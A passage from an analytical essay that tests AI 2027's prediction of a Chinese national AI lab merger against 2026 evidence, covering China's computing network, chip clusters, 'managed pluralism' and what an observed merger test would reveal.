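The pooling of computing power is similar. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in DigiChina's forum that the Five-Year Plan continues work on a national computing network that sends jobs to underused data centres. The owners keep their machines, and customers decide what to run on them. In September the industry ministry called for clusters of 10,000, 100,000 or more AI chips. In the same week the cloud company JD Cloud and the chip designer Moore Threads announced a cluster of 100,000 Chinese chips, according to Global Times' *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster*. Even if each chip matched an Nvidia H100, a generous assumption,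 the cluster would have a twentieth of the computing power that AI 2027 assumes the CDZ will have by February 2027. The two companies also plan to rent the cluster out.

Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, calls the Chinese system "managed pluralism", which fits what happened in 2026 better than "nationalization" does. Charles Sun of Yale, also in DigiChina's forum, goes a little further and writes that the state does not direct firms to build particular models or adopt particular chips. He seems right about models but overstates firms' freedom over chips, since officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese ones.

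### Why the missing merger proves little

None of this shows that Beijing would fail if it tried. Suppose someone began 2026 thinking it equally likely that Beijing could or could not merge its laboratories within months, and saw only a 10% chance that its leaders would order a merger that year. If no merger had happened by December, their estimate that Beijing could do it should fall only from 50% to about 47%, because no merger was the likely outcome either way. The lack of a merger would count much more against the prediction that the leaders would want to merge the companies by mid-2026, which is the claim AI 2027 gave reasons for.

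Beijing's willingness to order a merger depends partly on whether its leaders think they could carry it out. Xi's advisers may have considered a merger and rejected it because they expected researchers to leave, companies to hide chips and progress to stall. If so, the lack of an order is a sign that the leaders think their capacity is limited. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened or the government has not thought much about the question.

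To judge whether Beijing could merge the laboratories quickly, observers would need to see how companies responded to a government order. An order short of a full merger would be enough. Beijing could tell Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek to train one model together, or tell ByteDance to hand a tenth of its new chips to a shared project. If the companies delivered working code and their best engineers within a few months, and the shared model was as good as the ones they were building separately, the evidence that Beijing could carry out a fast takeover would be much stronger. If officials were still negotiating over who would lead a year later, or the companies had sent weaker engineers and their oldest chips, AI 2027's timetable would look much too short. Resignations by senior researchers would also count against it.

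The data group may be an earlier, milder version of this test. It needs ministries, provinces and state companies to give up data they have long guarded, and Vice-Premier Ding has publicly asked them to cooperate. If they are still withholding it in a year or two, it would be hard to believe that the same government could quickly merge private companies that have far more to lose.
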